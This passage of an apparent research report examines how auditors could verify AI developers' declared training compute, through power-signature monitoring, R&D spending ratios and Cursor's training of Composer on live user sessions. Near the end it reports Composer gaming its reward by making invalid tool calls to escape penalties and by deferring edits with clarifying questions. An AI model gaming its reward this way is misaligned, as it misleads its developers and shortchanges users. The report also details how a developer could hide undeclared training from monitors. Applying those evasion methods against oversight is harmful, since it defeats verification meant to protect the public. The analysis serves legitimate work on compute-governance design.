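The first figure can exceed 1 because the chip performs 8-bit operations at up to twice the 16-bit rate. All four figures are upper limits, and the true amounts may be smaller. The last three also depend on the auditor knowing the clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues say no method of checking it is ready for use. If the auditor doesn't know the clock speed, re-running the work leaves the figure at about 1.

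Even 0.059 of a cluster's capacity can be a lot of compute. A cluster of 1,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, has a capacity of 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 30 days, and 5.9% of that is 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. This is fifteen times the draft treaty's monitoring threshold and probably more than fifteen times what DeepSWE's training needed. The calculation assumes that the limit for one chip also applies to 1,000 chips together, but Kimpson and colleagues leave the limit for a whole facility as an open problem.

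### Matching physical signatures

The signature method identifies the kind of work a chip was doing. Training has a recognizable pattern because the chip runs a forward pass, a backward pass and a weight update in turn. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it. The weight update was the clearest sign of training. In the hardest case of disguised training, the software detected training in only 48% to 88% of recordings, but a rule based on the dip in power during the update raised this to at least 98%.

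An auditor can also do without examples of forbidden work. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors record a chip's power draw while they review the code it is running. Inspectors would then monitor only the power draw and raise an alarm if it differed from the recording.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested this idea on an H200 running a small model. The software learned only from recordings of inference and idle time. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained undeclared training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 1,000 chips would produce about 82,000 false alarms a month. The rate is very uncertain because it is based on one alarm, and an auditor could respond only to clusters of alarms, but a large site would still need a much lower rate.

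The reference recordings also have to be complete and uncorrupted. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of declared idle time, so the auditor would soon notice the mistake. Training that runs during the recording is more dangerous, because the monitor can then miss later training without raising alarms on anything else. Inspectors therefore need to control what the chip runs while they record it. They can also run known training from time to time to see whether the monitor detects it, although this test doesn't expose every corrupted recording.

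A cheaper option is to put one meter on the whole facility. Kimpson and colleagues tested the readings for a cycle that repeats about once a second, as chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. In simulations, they detected at least 96% of openly conducted training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. An auditor who applied the test continuously would get about 86 false alarms in 30 days.

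None of these experiments included reinforcement learning, whose weight updates should look like training but whose rollouts should look like customer inference. For MiMo-V2.6-Pro, where updates made up 43.5% of the cost, an auditor might recognize less than half of the run as training. To account for the rest, the auditor would need a separate signature for each declared service, and it is unclear whether power readings are precise enough to tell two services apart.

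### What can reduce the slack

The most direct remedy is to measure utilization on similar hardware. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with the best figures achieved on comparable workloads and refining them with theoretical models, but they expect significant uncertainty to remain. One reason is that a short test misses interruptions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21% for steady pre-training on Nvidia B300 chips, but an average of 18% when the slow periods after restarts are included. An auditor who used the steady figure would leave 14% of the chip-hours unexplained. For reinforcement learning, the auditor would also have to repeat the test as rollouts grew longer.

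If an honest developer can't reach the expected utilization, the auditor could provide technical help, perhaps for a fee, since the developer would save on electricity. Between rival countries, this help would transfer technology. Baker and colleagues thought the transfer would be modest because training runs commonly reached about 50% MFU. But DeepSeek-V3 reached 23% and Beam 21%, so the transfer may be larger than they expected. Even with help, some workloads won't reach the expected utilization. For example, a company that promises fast answers may deliberately run small batches, which leaves much of the chip's capacity unused.

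Finer sensors would mainly improve the power method. A meter on a whole building also records the power used by fans, processors and network equipment, so the auditor has to estimate and subtract this overhead. Measuring each AI chip avoids this, but may require changes to server design and, across the industry, millions of sensors. In the A100 tests, overhead caused about 70% of the uncertainty that remained after all the other checks. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that measuring it directly would lower the limit from 0.059 to 0.030.

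Better measurements are of little use if the developer exaggerates its declared FLOP. Baker and colleagues propose several checks against this, and they consider finding calculations in the declared code that serve no purpose the hardest. For inference, the auditor could also ask for some of the model's intermediate results to confirm that it did all the declared calculations. One of the stronger checks on pre-training requires the developer to process its data in a verifiably random order. That doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model produces the data during training. Records of individual workloads could fill part of this gap.

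Scher and Thiergart describe a way to exclude some chips from the calculation. In their version of compute accounting, a developer must show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. It could do so partly by dividing its chips into groups of, say, 128, with connections between groups that are fast enough for text but too slow for a large training run. The auditor then wouldn't need to know how efficiently each group works. However, the proposal is aimed at large pre-training runs. DeepSWE's developers used only 64 chips, which would fit inside one group.

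Baker and colleagues accept that sensors outside the chip are best suited to rules under which a small undeclared share of compute is not a major concern. They expect such a share to be tolerable mainly in the early years of an agreement, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. If some compute is still unexplained after all the checks, they would have the auditor first ask the developer to explain it, then re-run more of the developer's declared work and interview more of its staff. In an extreme case, the auditor could demand that the developer switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation.

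## OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai: compute spent on experiments and failed runs

Better utilization measurements help an auditor only with work that the developer has declared, and a recipe for a released model leaves out most of the work behind it. In their March 2026 analysis, Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of research and development (R&D) compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers, much smaller than OpenAI, that had to publish detailed accounts to list their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

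### How Epoch AI made the estimates

Each percentage is the estimated cost of a company's final runs divided by its reported spending on R&D compute. For MiniMax and Z.ai, the spending comes from the listing documents. For OpenAI, Epoch AI used press reports about documents the company showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter of that year were projections. The reports gave 2024 costs of $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but the $1 billion was only that year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it put the full research cost at $2 billion and the total at $5 billion. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share of final runs would fall to 8%.

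Companies pay for training months before they release a model. Denain and Wu therefore matched each spending period to models released about one quarter later.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending period | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Release dates of the models | April 2024 to March 2025 | 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 |
| R&D compute | About $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
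| Share of final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |
| Everything else | $4.5 billion | $109 million | $189 million |

They estimated the cost of a final run by converting its FLOP to chip-hours with the formula used above for R1-Zero, then multiplying by a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. They assumed 15% to 35% utilization for pre-training and fine-tuning. Their two utilization ranges for reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% and 1% to 10%, give very different costs. Using the geometric mean of each range, 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training costs about $2.6 million, while the same amount of reinforcement learning costs $6 million with the higher utilization range and $19 million with the lower one.

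Denain and Wu then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. Each of its 50,000 rounds drew a utilization, a price and, for models without a published figure, an amount of FLOP. Within a round, all models had the same price, and models with the same type of training had the same utilization, because Denain and Wu regard price and utilization as conditions of the market or the period. If the assumed utilization is too high, the cost estimates are all too low, and the errors don't average out.

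For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had better evidence about the hardware than about the FLOP. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. The middle values give 185 million chip-hours and about $390 million, which is most of OpenAI's total for final runs. The estimate ranges from $130 million with all the lowest values to $1.2 billion with all the highest.

The ranges are widest for the models most relevant to an audit for agents. Epoch AI allowed 1% to 30% of the base model's compute for OpenAI's o-series, which was trained to reason through reinforcement learning. For a group of GPT-4o updates that includes CUA, an agent that operates a computer, it allowed 1% to 100% of GPT-4o's compute.

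### Weak points in the figures

MiniMax's share depends heavily on a single video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu put its cost at between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million, and considered this reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, close to that of the other two companies. (The total still includes Hailuo's experiments, so the true share for the remaining models would be higher.)

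A later remark by MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, suggests the video estimate is too high. Yan said in August 2026 that text models were getting about four times the training resources of video models, according to 第一财经's *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (2026). If the same proportion had applied to final runs in 2025, video would have added about $4 million instead of $15 million, and final runs would have made up about 15% of the total.

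Denain and Wu put MiniMax's R&D compute spending at $141 million for the four quarters to September 2025, but a separate Epoch AI breakdown of company spending gives $142 million for the last three of those quarters alone. If the nine-month figure is right and the missing quarter cost as much as the others, MiniMax spent about $189 million, and the share spent on final runs falls to 17%. The figures for Z.ai are also hard to reconcile. Z.ai's spending is given as $216 million for the year to June 2025 and $183 million for the last six months of that period, which leaves only $33 million for the first six. The two analyses may define R&D compute differently. An auditor would have to resolve these discrepancies before using either company's ratio.

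These are all shares of spending, not of FLOP. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If OpenAI's other work ran at half the utilization of its final runs, the final runs would account for 17.5% of the FLOP, compared with 9.6% of the spending. An auditor who counts chip-hours should use the spending share, because a rented chip costs the same whether busy or idle.

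### What the rest contains

Epoch AI calculated the remaining R&D compute by subtraction, so it includes everything except the final runs of released models. Denain and Wu list experiments at various scales, synthetic data, unreleased models and tests of ideas, but they have no figures for how much compute each used.

Many of the experiments are small versions of a planned run, which test whether a method keeps working as the model grows. Others are ablations, in which researchers remove one part of a recipe and train again to see its effect. An ablation can also be a large run. Xiaomi's comparison run for MiMo-V2.6-Pro may have used half as much compute as the final run.

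The best public figure for experiments in reinforcement learning comes from the ScaleRL study. Its largest run used 100,000 of more than 400,000 GPU-hours, or at most 25% of the total, slightly above MiniMax's share. But ScaleRL was a study of training methods and did not develop a product. Xiaomi has published only some of its experiments.

Synthetic data takes compute because models have to write it and check it. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) describes a system in which one model produces solutions and another reviews and tests them. Z.ai also uses agents to build training tasks. Some convert real work into tasks, and others attempt each task to confirm that it is solvable and to look for ways to earn the reward without doing the work. An inspector watching the chips would see agents attempting tasks and a program scoring them, just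 as in the rollout phase of an undeclared run, but no weight update would follow, at least not immediately.

Denain and Wu calculate a final run's cost from the FLOP it needed, so their estimate includes the hours lost to crashes and restarts only if the assumed utilization is low enough to cover them. Otherwise, those hours are counted in the rest of the compute spending, along with experiments and failed runs.

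The rest also includes compute for models that a company sold to customers without releasing them publicly. Denain and Wu left these out of the final runs and expect this to have little effect on the ratios, because such models probably took a small amount of extra training on top of a public one. That is reasonable for a study of budgets, but an audit can't ignore these models, because an undeclared agent would probably come from the same kind of extra training.

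### How many agents would fit

A developer that declares only its final runs leaves 77% to 90% of its R&D compute unexplained. The next table compares this remainder with two runs described earlier. It uses $2 per chip-hour, except in the MiMo row, which compares dollars directly.

| Unexplained R&D compute | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 2.3 billion | 55 million | 95 million |
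| Number of runs costing as much as MiMo-V2.6-Pro's reinforcement learning | 1,700 | 42 | 72 |
| Number of runs as large as DeepSWE's | 245,000 | 5,900 | 10,300 |

The estimate of OpenAI's chip-hours is probably too high. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. A fleet growing at that rate would provide about 2 billion H100-hours during 2024. OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on R&D and inference together, so it paid more than $3 per H100-hour, not $2. At that price, the remainder is about 1.3 billion chip-hours, which is still enough for more than 140,000 runs the size of DeepSWE's.

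Compute budgets have grown a lot since the periods the study covers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and that about half of the 2025 compute went to R&D. That implies about $8 billion of R&D compute in 2025. By December 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s. At the same speed per chip, a fleet of that size would deliver the chip-hours used for DeepSWE's training in 19 seconds and those used for MiMo-V2.6-Pro's reinforcement learning in 15 to 45 minutes.

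The Chinese companies' filings show similar growth but less detail. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists R&D expenses of $252.8 million, up from $189.0 million in 2024, and attributes the rise mainly to cloud services for training. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) lists $296.9 million for that half-year. Z.ai spent about $317 million on R&D in the same six months. Neither company's interim announcement separates compute from other R&D costs, but both give the total pay of all employees. Subtracting that pay from R&D expenses leaves at least $228 million for MiniMax and $245 million for Z.ai, most of it probably compute.

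These accounts also show why an auditor should ask for usage records as well as bills. At the end of June 2026, Z.ai had prepaid RMB 1.24 billion for computing services and other items, and owed RMB 1.43 billion for computing it had already received. Each amount was more than half of its R&D expenses for the half-year. An auditor who relied on payment dates could assign much of the compute to the wrong period.

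### Declaring experiments by category

The least burdensome remedy is for developers to report how many chip-hours went to each type of work, such as scaling experiments, ablations, synthetic data, failed runs and unreleased models. A developer could produce these totals by labeling each job in the software that assigns work to chips. This would take researchers little time and reveal little about their ideas.

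The totals would also prove little, because they add up to the measured compute whether or not the labels are true. A developer could hide an agent's training by labeling it an ablation, and that label might even be accurate. If Xiaomi had never released Pro, its 20-step comparison run would still have been an ablation that produced a trained agent. A more useful category would depend on what the job did to a model, for example "any job that updated weights using rewards from tasks with tools".

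A developer that labels jobs falsely runs some risk of being caught, because employees can contradict the labels and an inspector can compare them with plans, code and saved models. But this risk deters cheating only if someone examines individual jobs.

### Itemizing jobs above a threshold

A stricter rule would require a separate entry for every job above a certain size, with its code, starting weights, data and result. The number of entries can't exceed the undeclared chip-hours divided by the threshold:

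maximum number of entries = chip-hours outside final runs ÷ threshold

| Threshold in chip-hours | OpenAI, per year | MiniMax, per year | Z.ai, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.5 million | 109,000 | 189,000 |
| 10,000 | 226,000 | 5,500 | 9,500 |
| 100,000 | 23,000 | 550 | 950 |

These are upper limits at $2 per chip-hour. The real numbers would be lower because some jobs are far above the threshold and others are below it.

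A threshold of 100,000 chip-hours would be manageable for all three companies and would cover a run like MiMo-V2.6-Pro's. Even a threshold of 10,000 would miss DeepSWE's run, which used 9,216. If the threshold were 500, the lower end of the range for the smallest run that matters, MiniMax, which had 568 employees in June 2026, might have to file about 300 entries a day. Software could fill in most of each entry, but someone would still have to explain the unusual ones.

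Developers could also split a run into smaller jobs, because reinforcement learning runs save a copy of the weights at regular intervals and a later job can continue from any saved copy. DeepSWE's steps took about 46 chip-hours each, so its 200 steps could appear as 20 jobs of about 460 chip-hours, each below the lowest threshold in the table.

The rule therefore has to count compute along the whole chain of jobs that led to a set of weights. For each job, the developer would record which saved weights it started from, and the auditor would add up the chip-hours back to a declared model. Researchers need much of this information anyway to repeat their own experiments. The auditor should count only the jobs in that chain, because counting every job that started from the same base model would put most of a company's experiments over the threshold.

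Small jobs remain a problem because a false record can break a chain. If jobs below the threshold made up a tenth of MiniMax's undeclared compute, they would total 5.5 million chip-hours, enough for about 590 runs the size of DeepSWE's. The rule would need to cap the total compute used by these jobs, but a developer with good reasons to run many small experiments could easily exceed the cap.

The loss of secrecy may be the heaviest burden on honest developers. Denain and Wu note that if most spending is exploration, a competitor who learns what works can reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost. A competitor could learn what works from a complete list of experiments, including failed ones, so developers would have good reason to resist giving that list to an inspector who might leak it or later work for a rival.

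### Re-running a sample of jobs

Re-running jobs tests whether the entries are true. If the auditor picks a share *s* of all jobs at random and re-running always exposes a false entry, the chance of catching at least one of *k* false entries is

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

If a developer hid a run the size of DeepSWE's by recording it as 20 harmless experiments, re-running 1% of all jobs would have an 18% chance of catching it. Re-running 5% would raise the chance to 64%, and 10% would raise it to 88%. Splitting the run helps the developer stay below an itemizing threshold but makes the run easier to catch by sampling. If the developer recorded it as one large job, a 1% sample would have only a 1% chance of catching it, so the auditor should re-run a larger share of the large jobs.

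Re-running 10% of MiniMax's 55 million undeclared chip-hours in full would cost about $11 million a year at $2 per chip-hour, or 8% of its R&D compute budget. A cheaper method is to repeat only a short section of each sampled job, starting from saved weights. One step of a DeepSWE-sized run takes half a percent of the run's compute. But the developer would have to store intermediate weights for thousands of experiments, including many that its researchers would normally delete.

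Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat than ordinary training because rollouts involve random choices, and a website or tool may respond differently the second time. An auditor could avoid this by repeating only the weight updates from recorded rollouts, but that would check only part of the work. Failed jobs are even harder to repeat, because an auditor can't reproduce a crash caused by a faulty memory chip. A strict reproducibility rule would therefore most hurt honest teams with unreliable hardware or unusual methods.

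Even a perfect re-run would not expose a misleading label. If a developer accurately records the training of an agent but calls it an ablation, the re-run will still match the recorded numbers.

### Comparing ratios across companies

An auditor could check whether the share of a developer's R&D compute that went to final runs is normal. Companies would then have to report only two numbers, and the auditor wouldn't need to look at individual jobs. But figures from three companies are far too few to define what is normal. If such shares followed a bell curve, the three estimates would give a 95% prediction interval of 0% to 49% for a fourth company, even without counting the considerable error in each estimate.

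Honest companies also have good reasons to spend different shares of their compute on final runs. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share, since they can learn from others which ideas work. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's.

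Ratios can also change quickly within one company. Yan told investors that MiniMax adjusts how it divides compute according to each model's stage, business needs and expected returns. R&D took about 74% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 but about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* notes that OpenAI's training runs stopped growing at their earlier pace while companies kept building data centres. That would lower the share of compute used for final runs even if OpenAI reported its work just as honestly as before.

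Z.ai says that its GLM-5.3 model has the same architecture and number of parameters as GLM-5.2, and differs only in a month of expanded post-training, mainly reinforcement learning on long tasks. In Z.ai's own test, the new model completed over 50% more coding tasks. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 private, the compute used to train it would have counted as everything else instead of as final runs, and the company's ratio would have fallen. An auditor could not have distinguished that training from a month of unsuccessful experiments.

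A hidden run would barely change the ratio. If MiniMax had secretly spent another $2.62 million on a run like MiMo-V2.6-Pro's, the share of its compute spending that went to final runs would have fallen from 22.6% to 22.2%. OpenAI's share would have changed by less than 0.01 percentage points.

More companies may soon publish figures. Denain and Wu hope for data from OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic if those companies list their shares, and Osawa's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* cites a report that the Chinese developer Moonshot has applied for a listing. Listing documents would help only if they separate R&D compute from other costs. MiniMax and Z.ai did this when they listed, but not in their interim results since.

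## Cursor's Composer: user sessions and serving capacity in reinforcement learning

OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai budget research compute separately from the compute that serves customers. At Cursor, which makes a coding assistant of the same name, the two overlap. Its Composer models read a user's code, run commands and edit files. Cursor trains them partly on customers' sessions, which take the place of rollouts. It also generates simulated rollouts, some of them on chips that usually serve customers. Because the customers' sessions are real service, even a fully accurate service log will include part of the training. The simulated rollouts are work beyond serving customers, but a developer could record them as service.

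Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company. The product has been called Grok Build since November, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026). The training described here took place before the purchase.

### Learning from Tab suggestions

Cursor first trained on user reactions with Tab, a small model that predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the user accepts with probability *p*, showing the suggestion earns on average

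0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore gets the most reward by showing only those suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

Cursor's Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor could deploy a checkpoint and collect the data for the next update in 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. The number of accepted suggestions per request therefore barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), because the model had mainly learned to withhold bad suggestions.

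### A new Composer every five hours

Cursor described a similar method for Composer in March 2026. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that the hardest thing to simulate in training is the person who directs the agent, and real sessions avoid that problem. One cycle goes as follows:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to its users.
2. Software in the users' editors records their reactions, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from their sessions.
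3. Cursor's software turns the reactions into rewards.
4. The training software calculates how to change the weights and updates them.
5. Cursor runs the new checkpoint on its tests, including CursorBench, a benchmark based on its own engineers' coding sessions.
6. If the results are no worse, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

Each cycle takes about five hours. Because the cycle is short, nearly all the training data comes from the version of the model that Cursor is updating.

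Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, giving different versions to different users and comparing the results. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell 3.13%, and latency (the wait for a response) fell 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Cursor has not published how many cycles they took.

### The extra compute in one cycle

When a developer uses customers' sessions as rollouts, the service has already generated the text, and the customers' reactions replace most of the scoring. That leaves the update, which by the usual rule takes 6 of the 8 FLOP per active parameter per token. The developer saves a larger share of chip-hours than of FLOP, since updates took less than half of the chip-hours in MiMo-V2.6-Pro's reinforcement learning.

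The next table estimates the update for one cycle. It assumes a model with 32 billion active parameters, as in Composer 2, and chips with a maximum of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. It also assumes Cursor trains once on every token it collects.

| Tokens collected | FLOP for the update | Chip-hours at 40% utilization | Chip-hours at 5% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 130 | 1,070 |
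| 5 billion | 9.6 × 10²⁰ | 670 | 5,330 |
| 10 billion | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 1,330 | 10,670 |

At five hours per cycle, a developer could complete 144 cycles in 30 days. If each cycle used 5 billion tokens, the updates would take 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP in total, or between 96,000 and 768,000 chip-hours. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires monitoring at 10²² FLOP, which eleven cycles would exceed in just over two days, although a single cycle would be far below it. An auditor therefore has to add up successive updates to the same model, and has to know whether the applicable law counts the compute used to generate responses for paying customers.

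The auditor also has to avoid counting that generation twice. If the service log includes the sessions and the auditor still applies the full 8 FLOP per parameter per token to the declared training, the expected compute will be too high by 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per cycle. At 10% utilization, this is about 890 chip-hours per cycle, or 128,000 in 30 days. An undeclared run of that size would go unnoticed because the compute used would not exceed the compute expected.

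Idle chips give a developer more room to hide work. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says in the Sequoia Capital interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that training on live sessions leaves GPUs unused for long periods while the developer waits for new data. If a developer reserved 1,000 chips for an update every five hours, and each update took 670 chip-hours, the chips would work for about 40 minutes of each five-hour cycle. A record of reserved chip-hours would look the same whether the chips spent the rest of the time idle or training something else, but a power meter would show the difference.

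### What an inspector could still find

The weight updates run on the developer's own chips every few hours, and power sensors like those of Gargiulo and Kulp could probably still identify them as training.

The frequent checkpoints also give inspectors good evidence. A developer on this schedule produces four or five new versions a day and tests each one before release. An inspector could require a cryptographic fingerprint of every version the developer serves and ask the developer to explain each change with a declared update.

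Stored sessions are harder to find by their size, because 5 billion tokens of text, at about four bytes per token, take up only 20 gigabytes. The inspector would have to check which programs read the sessions and examine the code that turns user reactions into rewards. Some of the recording software runs on customers' computers, where outsiders can examine it. But companies record user behavior for many reasons, so finding such software doesn't prove that they train on the data.

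Token counts and bills don't help here because the sessions are real customer requests, and every number in the service log may be correct.

A developer can't easily use this method to train an agent in secret. Cassano points out that the model must already be good enough for people to want to use it before it can learn from them. Anyone with an account could also test the model's new capabilities. The greater risk is that a developer saves the session transcripts and trains a different, unreleased model on them. Glasseek's first stage showed that imitating transcripts can improve an agent a lot with a few hundred chip-hours of compute.

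### Limits of learning from users

User reactions are a noisy signal. A person may delete good code because the plan changed, or keep bad code without noticing. Simulated training reduces noise by comparing many attempts at the same task, but a user's request normally produces only one session. Jackson and colleagues found that they needed large batches to make progress. Failed experiments also do more harm with real users, because a bad rollout spoils somebody's work rather than just wasting some GPU time.

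Most sessions in March 2026 were short enough for Composer to get feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. As agents take on longer tasks, users will check the agents' work less often. Jackson and colleagues expect the feedback on longer tasks to be clearer, because the user judges a finished result, but there will be less of it. Cassano expects that Cursor will have to lengthen the cycle again as a result.

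The model can also learn to exploit the reward. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail at a task, which let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. Later, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. If Cursor hadn't corrected this, the number of edits would have fallen sharply.

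Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to notice with real users, because in a simulation a model that cheats just gets a higher score. That may be true when the cheating annoys users, but Cursor discovered the clarifying questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, which a developer could also do in a simulation.

For these reasons, live sessions add to simulated training but don't replace it. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which supplied the inference for Composer 2's training, describes them as a bonus.

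### Simulated rollouts on serving chips

Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model with 1.04 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor continued pre-training the model, mostly on code, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on simulated coding tasks.

The reinforcement learning ran as separate services. One tightly connected cluster updated the weights. Fireworks ran the model that generated the rollouts, on clusters in the United States and Europe. Virtual machines elsewhere held the code the model was working on. After each update, the training cluster uploaded the weight changes to ordinary cloud storage, and each inference cluster downloaded them.

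This arrangement lets a developer generate rollouts wherever it has spare chips. Cassano says the Composer 2 run used four clusters in total, and that Cursor also borrowed chips from the service for the previous model, Composer 1.5, when few people were using it. Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* explains that the arrangement is appealing because few developers can get one giant cluster, but many have capacity scattered across regions. Another Fireworks AI page describes training and production traffic for Composer 2 as sharing one pool of GPUs.

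Many developers do something similar. According to *PEARL* (2026), DeepSeek generates rollouts for its V4 model on chips that it can reclaim at any moment for more urgent work, and Moonshot and the American company Prime Intellect expand onto idle machines. An auditor who finds rollouts on serving chips should therefore check whether the developer declared them, since their presence alone is not suspicious.

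How much of a run a developer can move to serving chips depends on the developer's software. Cassano argues that well-optimized generation needs only one chip for every three that do updates, or a quarter of the total. This matches the usual rule of 2 FLOP per parameter per token for generation and 6 for updates. Dzhulgakov says developers conventionally give generation two-thirds of the chips. If generation runs on serving chips, an auditor who sees only the training cluster could therefore miss between a quarter and two-thirds of the run's chip-hours.

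In some systems the borrowed chips never stop serving customers. In *ROSE*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, replayed a day of real customer requests on eight H800s and measured an average compute utilization of 18.9%. A company needs enough chips for sudden peaks, so much of their capacity is unused most of the time. The researchers built software that keeps the customers' model and the rollout model in the same chip's memory. Customers' requests always run first, and rollouts use the spare capacity because a delay of a few seconds matters little for them.

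When demand jumps, the software takes memory back from the rollouts and moves the interrupted ones to other chips. In tests with up to 64 borrowed serving chips, training ran 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast as on systems with a fixed set of chips, and the service still met its response-time targets.

A simple count of chip-hours misses rollouts that share chips with serving, because those chips were already on and recorded as serving. A method that estimates operations from power use could still detect the extra work.

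### How much of a serving fleet a run would take

Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces figures that DeepSeek published for one day of its service in February 2025. The service used 278 servers at its peak and 226.75 on average, each with eight H800s. At night, when demand was low, DeepSeek moved servers to research and training. The gap between the peak and the average is 410 chips, or 9,840 chip-hours a day, which is slightly more than DeepSWE's entire training run used.

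The same figures show how fast a large service can process text. DeepSeek's models received 608 billion input tokens that day, of which 342 billion were already in a cache. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) says the day's revenue would have been $562,027 if all tokens had been billed at R1's prices, which implies that the models generated about 168 billion tokens. Excluding the cached tokens, the chips processed about 434 billion tokens, or 10 million per chip-hour.

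MiMo-V2.6-Pro's reinforcement learning was much slower. Its rollouts and grading made up 56.5% of the cost, or about 246,000 chip-hours if Xiaomi used 4,000 chips for both of its models. The rollouts it trained on contained 81 to 111 billion tokens. Generating them at DeepSeek's serving speed would have taken only 8,000 to 11,000 chip-hours. The comparison overstates DeepSeek's advantage, because long agent sessions need more attention compute and Xiaomi also had to generate rollouts that it discarded. Still, the estimate gives a lower limit on the chip-hours that a developer with very efficient software would need.

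| Work moved to serving chips for six days | Chips needed | Share of DeepSeek's 2,224 chips | Share of 20,000 chips | Share of 200,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A run the size of DeepSWE's | Up to 64 | 2.9% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro's rollouts and grading, based on its cost | 1,700 | 77% | 8.5% | 0.9% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro's rollouts at DeepSeek's serving speed | 56 to 77 | 2.5% to 3.5% | 0.3% to 0.4% | 0.03% to 0.04% |

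Cassano says that Cursor has tens of thousands of GPUs, so the column for 20,000 chips is the closest match. A developer could reduce every share tenfold by spreading the work over 60 days.

Composer 2's own run was probably larger than MiMo's, but its size is uncertain. Digital Applied (2026) quotes Cursor employee Lee Robinson as saying that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base, and reports that the original Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. A chart described in BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* shows Kimi K2 and K2.5 with equal shares of the compute. Together, these figures imply about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the base and 1.8 × 10²⁵ for Cursor's own training.

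Cursor hasn't published how much of this was reinforcement learning. If a tenth of it was, the rollouts would have taken about 1.25 million chip-hours at 10% utilization, or 4% of a 20,000-chip fleet's time over two months.

Robinson made that statement only after Cursor had announced Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi. The connection became public after Moonshot employees examined the model, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). An auditor who relied on the announcement would have had the wrong starting point for the recipe.

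### Comparing token counts with bills

If a developer records rollouts as customer traffic, its logs will contain more tokens than its customers used. An auditor can look for this gap by comparing the logs with customers' bills.

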